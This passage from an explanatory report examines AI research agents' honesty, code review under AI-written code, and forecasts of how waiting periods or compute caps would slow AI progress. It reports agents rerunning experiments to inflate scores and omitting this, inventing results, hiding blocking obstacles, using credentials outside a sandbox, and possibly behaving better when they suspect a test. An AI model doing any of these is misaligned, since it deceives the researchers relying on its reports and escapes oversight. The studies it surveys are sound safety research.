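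Both models recognised in their transcripts that this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model in training. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own, so the researchers had to check every result themselves. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating on purpose, confused or behaving incoherently. Plain confusion seems the least likely, since the models had noted the problem in their reasoning.

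The problem also appeared in the highest-scoring model Epoch tested, GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the paper during training. It got its score by partly rebuilding the published method, but its write-up didn't mention the method, even though the model had searched the starting code for the method's name. One task is too few to estimate how often models mislead in this way, but it shows that current models sometimes do so in the kind of work companies want to automate.

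### Inventing results and mixing them up

Earlier studies found many false results, though not all of them came from dishonesty. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes invented numbers from real numbers that an agent reports for the wrong experiment. Reporting a real number for the wrong experiment can easily be an honest mistake. It can also be harder to catch, because a checker who searches the records for the number will find it.

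That paper cites MLR-Bench, a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues, in which coding agents produced invented or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. The figure combines misconduct with incompetence, since invalid results aren't always made up, and the agents tested are now more than a year old. The paper also cites *Into the Unknown* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), which recorded 114 breaches of research integrity. Most were claims of work that the agent had never done, or numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

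*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three leading agents in 13 fields of computer science, with little extra software to guide their work. The agents' biggest weakness was experimental rigour. They routinely failed to plan experiments properly, carry them out properly or report them faithfully. Better skills would fix the planning and execution, but not necessarily the reporting.

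*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) comes closest to testing why agents make up results. In the study, an AI system wrote a paper and revised it in response to feedback. When the feedback asked for an experiment the system had not run, its writing agent often invented the results. It still tended to do so when the researchers explicitly told it not to, unless they also gave it enough correct information about the real experiments.

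This failure fits neither category neatly. The agent broke a clear instruction, which counts as misalignment. But giving it better information helped, so it may have been trying to satisfy the feedback when it had nothing true to report. This kind of misconduct may be easier to prevent than to detect. To detect it, a person would have had to go through the files of experimental results, because a reviewer who reads only the paper can't tell whether an experiment took place.

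The most encouraging evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which agents wrote two papers on AI. The researchers read all the code the agents had committed and the raw record of the models' calls, and were surprised to find that the agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Seven of 11 people surveyed had thought the agent would cherry-pick its results or search the data for a publishable one. Subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the lead agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five. The papers still had faults that would have got them rejected, such as running over the page limit.

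Two papers are a small sample, but they suggest that AI can do some of the checking. These agents were also more honest than those in InnovationEval, possibly because their goal was different. The InnovationEval agents were told to improve a score and were failing to do so, whereas a paper can report that an idea didn't work. If so, companies could make AI research more trustworthy by accepting negative results, though many of them want AI to do work that has a score to improve.

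### Developers' tests of conduct

OpenAI and Anthropic also test how their models behave, separately from the quality of the models' work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

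In research, this omission could matter more than its mildness suggests. If an agent can't find one of five data files and analyses the other four without saying so, its result may be correct for those four. But a colleague who doesn't know the fifth file was left out will trust the result too much, and the numbers won't look wrong.

A lack of skill doesn't seem to cause the omissions. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced them, so the models can notice and report obstacles when told to. A failure that an instruction can largely fix shouldn't limit automation for long, though someone has to discover the failure before they can write the instruction.

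Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.2 would go beyond its permitted resources in a deliberately weakened sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The rate had already fallen to 3.3% with Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. The test measures conduct, since a model needs some skill to find and use credentials that don't belong to the task.

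The fall from 39% suggests that developers can greatly reduce one kind of misconduct within months. Better training tasks may be part of the reason, since Anthropic has found that defective ones contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. But even a low rate can produce many incidents at scale. If the rate in ordinary work were only a thousandth of 3.1%, a company whose agents did a million tasks a month would have about 31 incidents a month. The real rate could be higher or lower, because Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox.

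Models also often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes an alignment test in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse in real work, so the 3.1% could be too low. Part of the improvement over Mythos 5 could also come from recognising the test, since Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models.

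### A company that doubled its code changes

The studies of research agents show that people have good reasons to check AI's work, but they don't show whether checking slows anyone down. The best evidence on that comes from ordinary software companies, where a developer submits a change as a pull request and a colleague usually reviews the code before it becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that makes business software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The study covered 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

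| Measure | Before | April 2026 or end of study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who left a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests per developer more than doubled. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers over the same months. On their cautious estimate, AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase happened across all developers at once in early 2026, and AI could have caused some, all or none of it. Pull requests also got larger, so the developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

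The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. If people had still reviewed the same share of pull requests, with the same number per reviewer, output could have grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Instead, the company gave reviewers more work and let AI do much of the reviewing. By a rough calculation from these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

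Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results suggest that much of the human review had not been preventing obvious failures, or that AI reviewers prevented them well enough. They are weaker evidence that the code was sound, because people who read less code may also notice fewer faults. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain.

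In the study, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than the same author's other changes in the same month, after allowing for size. They also received about 9% more human comments. They went through no more rounds of revision, so reviewers weren't sending back more faulty work. The study doesn't separate distrust of AI from ordinary reviewing, so reviewers may have trusted the AI-written changes less or found them harder to understand.

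### Do people check AI's code more closely?

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. It found that people reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and that the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of it. If distrust strongly limited the use of AI, one would expect people to check AI-written code more often than human-written code.

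He and colleagues found no such gap when they compared changes by the same author in the same month. The lower rate in the other study may therefore reflect who uses AI and what they use it for. Neither result suggests that people give AI-written code extra scrutiny by default.

Reviewers in *Comprehension Audits* also left about half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024, on both human-written and AI-written changes. Longer changes could explain part of this drop, since a change with 50% more lines and the same number of comments has a rate one-third lower. But reviewers don't seem to have increased their effort in line with the amount of code.

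AI reviewers may not relieve the pressure either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) combined interviews with a survey in which around 1,000 developers answered questions about using AI for review. The survey results don't support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty caused by more pull requests. But the interviews suggest that teams turn to AI because they have too much to review. The survey could therefore miss a benefit, since a team that uses AI reviewers and still struggles with the volume might be better off than it would have been without them.

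### More code, few extra releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. Downloads did not rise to match.

Code review could explain some of this gap. Developers who produce nearly three times as much code will wait longer for colleagues to approve it unless those colleagues also speed up or check less. But Amdahl's law can explain the gap even if nobody distrusts the AI's code. If coding takes 36% of the work behind a release, AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before, releases rise by about 30%. The rest of the work might be deciding what to build, talking to customers or testing the product, which people did before AI wrote any code.

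Poor fit between AI tools and some code may also contribute. In the company that He and colleagues studied, starting to use AI raised developers' output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the gain was about 12%, too small to distinguish from no effect. A general distrust of AI would not easily explain the difference, because the same people used the same tools in both. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause.

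Some of the extra code may do work of little value that nobody would have paid for before. Download figures fit this explanation, since users did not respond to the additional activity. Each release may also contain more changes than it used to, so counting releases would understate what developers achieved.

Review, the other parts of the job and low-value code probably all contribute to releases lagging behind coding, but the published figures don't show how much each matters. Records of how long finished code waits for approval would help measure the effect of review, as would a comparison with developers who work alone. If their releases also lagged far behind their coding, review by colleagues could not be the main cause.

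The gap may be smaller in AI research. A researcher can use new code in an experiment the same day, without waiting for a product release or for customers to want it. But an experiment is useful only if its results are correct, and the agents in InnovationEval misreported their results. An AI company can therefore skip some review of routine code with little apparent harm, as the company in the study by He and colleagues did, but accepting research results unchecked would be riskier.

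## Estimates of how much a pause or waiting period slows progress

In November 2026 Anthropic put off its next pretraining run by at least six weeks and announced a 14-day waiting period for new frontier models. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the waiting period to slow AI progress several times as much as the delay if Anthropic keeps it in place, because the waiting period applies to every new frontier model.

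### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's trial

Amodei wants a law that stops companies from using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later ones until 60 to 90 days have passed, according to a passage that Lifland quotes. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He presents the wait as a way to keep AI from building its own successors without human involvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote his description of it as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

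Anthropic's own trial waiting period lasts 14 days, during which the company can still use the new model for safety work. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) describes the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 days he recommends as a sign of commercial pressure on AI companies.

Anthropic might have spent some of the 14 days on testing anyway, since by November it was already holding back one model from full internal use, partly to test it. The wait adds only the days beyond what testing would have taken.

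### What one wait costs

As with the pretraining delay, researchers carry on with the previous model during a waiting period, so the cost depends on how much faster the new one would have made them. Let *s*₁ be the speed of research with the old model and *s*₂ the speed with the new one. In a wait of *L* days, researchers do the work that would have taken *L* × *s*₁/*s*₂ days with the new model. The wait therefore costs

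*L* × (1 − *s*₁/*s*₂)

days. If the new model would make research 25% faster, a 14-day wait costs 2.8 days. If it would double the speed, the wait costs 7 days. A 60-day wait would cost 12 days or 30 days in the same two cases.

A single wait can't delay the company by more than the length of the wait, but the company must wait again with each new model. The total delay therefore also depends on how many models it builds before it reaches the capability in question.

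### When models arrive faster than the wait allows

Suppose the first model takes 64 days to develop and each new model doubles the speed of research (both figures are invented). Without a wait, the second model takes 32 days, the third 16, and so on. The table shows the day the company finishes each model.

| Model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 96 | 103 | 126 |
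| 3 | 112 | 126 | 158 |
| 4 | 120 | 141 | 188 |
| 5 | 124 | 149 | 204 |
| 6 | 126 | 156 | 219 |
| 7 | 127 | 160 | 227 |

With a 14-day wait, each model up to the fourth adds 7 days to the delay, as the formula predicts. The formula stops working at the fifth model, which the company finishes on day 149. Nobody may use the fourth model for capability research until day 155, so the company has to build the fifth with the help of the third.

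From then on, the wait sets a minimum time for each round of self-improvement, in which one model helps to build the next. Even a model that could build its successor in an hour couldn't start until 14 days after the company had finished building that model. Ten rounds therefore take at least 140 days. Without a wait, every model after the seventh would arrive within one more day. The minimum applies to these rounds, not to the release of new models, because the company can keep building models with help from older ones.

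Because of that loophole, longer waits also have diminishing returns. In this example, a 14-day wait delays the seventh model by 33 days (2.4 times the wait), while a 60-day wait delays it by 100 days (1.7 times the wait).

### The AI Futures Project's model

A real forecast needs estimates of how much each model will speed up research and how many models will come before a given milestone. Most of the published delay estimates rely on the AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's simulation of AI progress. In outline, it works like this:

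1. The forecasters project how much computing power and how many researchers a leading company will have. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, a post on LessWrong, puts the assumed growth in computing power at about 180% a year and notes that it does not respond to AI progress.
2. The simulation combines the computing power used for training with the efficiency of the algorithms. The result is effective compute, which determines how capable the company's AI is.
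3. More capable AI can do more of the coding and has better research taste. By ronbodkin's account, the model assumes that AI's taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. An AI with the taste of a median researcher would then match roughly the best one in 700 after a year.
4. Faster coding lets the company run more experiments, and better taste helps it to learn more from each of them. Its algorithms therefore improve faster.
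5. Better algorithms raise effective compute, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

A waiting period adds a delay between steps 3 and 4, because researchers can only use AI that is at least *L* days old. The company's staff and chips stay the same.

The forecasters must also decide how capable AI has to be to automate coding. They originally used METR's time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers. They measure the gain over working without AI, so if engineers work three times as fast with it, the gain is 2. They estimate how long this gain takes to double and project it forward until AI can do the coding alone.

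The model's main milestones are:

- **Automated Coder:** a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate nearly all white-collar work.

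### Days, weeks and months

| Measure | Source | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay, with research continuing | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every model | Lifland | SAR | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every model | Lifland | TED-AI | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
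| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | SAR | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | TED-AI | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | Larsen and Dean | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

Lifland's figures are medians, and the simulated delays vary widely around them. For the 60- to 90-day wait, Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

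The estimate for the pretraining delay fits the simple formula if the delayed model would have made research 5% to 8% faster. That is a modest gain for a new frontier model, so Lifland's view that the estimate is slightly too low seems reasonable.

Gould and Bostock get longer delays mainly because they measure the delay to a later milestone. A 14-day wait delays the automation of AI research by about two weeks, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by four weeks, and superintelligence by a little over five weeks. The 60-day figures follow the same pattern.

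The two sets of figures agree well, but both come from the AI Futures Model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. They also apply to a case in which the frontier companies observe the wait. If Anthropic waits alone and OpenAI reaches a milestone first, the world might reach that milestone no later than it would have without the wait.

### How far to trust the model

The model has already failed to predict one large change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's findings at Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a less than 4% chance of such a large speedup by November.

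The forecasters then kept only the simulated runs that matched METR's estimate. In these runs, the median date for SAR was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later again. They made only a preliminary attempt to find out why the model had been wrong, and reached no strong conclusion.

Their forecasts had moved a lot before that too. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. They have also overestimated the pace of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared events with *AI 2027*, a scenario their group published in 2025. Measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. However, they calculated that by November AI's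 contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

A forecasting model can be wrong about dates and still be roughly right about delays, because each delay is the difference between two simulated futures, one with a waiting period and one without, and an error that affects both will partly cancel out. The estimated delay depends most on how much each new AI model speeds up research. Outsiders know little about that, partly because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence.

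In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin divides research taste into two skills. One is getting a result from a small experiment to hold up in a large one, which AI can practise because the large experiment shows whether it was right. The other is judging whether the measured result reflects anything of value, which is much harder to check. If AI improves at both as quickly as the AI Futures Project assumes, ronbodkin's version of the model reaches TED-AI in June 2027. If AI improves at the second skill by only half a standard deviation for each year of progress, TED-AI arrives 20 months later, in February 2029.

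Slower improvement could make a waiting period more or less effective. Each wait would slow research less, because each new model would add less to the speed of research. But the company would develop more models before it reached TED-AI, and would have to wait for each one.

The broad ordering of the estimates will probably survive these doubts better than the figures themselves. The exact number of days deserves little trust.

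### Is 14 days enough?

In his September essay, Amodei argued that even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals fall well short of that, since a 60-day wait would add about four months.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes that Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control of its AI. If all progress stopped during each wait, the waits would delay that outcome by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He calls this figure optimistic, and the formula gives a shorter total delay of about 17 days if each model makes research 25% faster, or 42 days if each doubles the speed of research.

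Häggström's main objection would stand even if the waits delayed progress by the full 84 days. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do, and that Anthropic could abandon the project. Amodei replies in effect that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. They therefore disagree mostly about how dangerous the work is and whether one company's restraint would prevent a disaster or only change who causes it.

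Amodei's view that six weeks is a substantial delay in such a close race makes more sense commercially. A developer can lose a good deal of business if its model reaches customers six weeks late, even if research has barely slowed.

The closeness of the race may also explain why Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own but wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. By Lifland's estimates, the shorter wait would set Anthropic back about two weeks by the time AI automates its research, and a company with a lead of a few months would still be ahead. The longer wait would set it back about two months, which could be most of that lead.

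A law would remove this problem among US companies but not between the United States and China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main US advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, not a research lead of a few months. As AI takes over more of the research, that computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments. If Parrack is right, the United States could slow down somewhat and still stay ahead. Lifland, however, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the US lead allows, so he wants an international agreement.

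### Which models have to wait

The wording of a waiting-period rule can matter as much as the length of the wait. If the rule covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, a company could make many small improvements and start using each one immediately. If instead every small change restarts the wait, staff may never get to use an up-to-date model.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait. Small improvements then add up until the company has to wait again. The company would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and could use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

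Under this plan, the company could continue training the model during the wait. annawang decided against blocking training too, because a block would give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and because better algorithms would accumulate and allow a sudden jump later. An auditor could also allow early use of one version in an emergency, such as when a company needs a newly repaired model to counter a harmful one.

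Lifland and colleagues first suggested a much longer wait in August, with companies using only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would slow research and also delay the point at which AI could sabotage the research or train its successor to share its aims.

### Caps on computing power

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by a year. The cap would cut capability research at the company in their example by more than three quarters. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that the time should be used to set up a more lasting policy.

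In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) point out that a cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect in the long run. This fits the worked example, in which a wait slows progress only a little while AI adds little to research, but sets a minimum on how long progress takes once AI improves very quickly. elifland and romeo consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

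A cap requires someone to decide what counts as capability research. Larsen and Dean include any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. Companies would log every job on their chips and sort the jobs with the help of AI to produce the audited disclosures, perhaps every two weeks. Larsen and Dean accept that a company determined to cheat could get around the basic version, but think extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21%.

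The August proposal by Lifland and colleagues avoids part of this problem. It would require companies to spend, for example, at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Companies would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research. They would gain little from disguising capability research as safety research, since rivals could read it, so auditors would not have to judge whether the safety research was genuine.

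In Gan's economic model, if customers stand to gain a lot from more advanced AI, it is better to take computing power for safety from customers than from capability research, because cutting that research delays the more advanced AI. If customers would gain less, it makes sense to take some from capability research as well.

### California's SB 27

In December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced a California bill, SB 27, that would enact both kinds of limit. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the limits would start on 1 April 2027 and apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The bill leaves the size of the cap and the length of the wait blank, so nobody can yet estimate the delay with any confidence. Lifland and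 colleagues think it might be a year or so, which they call quite optimistic. They support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

The wait would start from the developer's last change to a model's weights. Until it ended, the developer could train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier research. Customers would face no such limit, so a start-up could use a new model for AI research immediately. Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would reach the developer.

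They are more concerned about an exemption for models below 10²⁵ operations. They think algorithms are improving so quickly that a new model just under the limit could already outperform the larger, older models allowed after a wait of several months. That would require much faster progress than the estimate Carlsmith cites, in which better algorithms take more than two years to make up for a tenfold gap in computing power. The loophole may therefore start out smaller than they fear, but it would grow as algorithms improved.

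Enforcement would also be slow. Developers would have to report how they use their computing power, but could choose how to measure that use. The bill requires independent checks of these reports only from October 2028. Daily fines for each violation could reach $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue that the bill leaves blank.

A federal law could still override a state law like this one. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that federal law should instead set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

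The bill may come too late to have the effect its supporters want, even if it passes quickly. Kokotajlo's median date for SAR is May 2027, a month after the limits would start, and the other forecasters' medians fall later that year. If these forecasts are right, AI will have fully automated AI research more than a year before anyone independent has to check that companies are obeying the cap.
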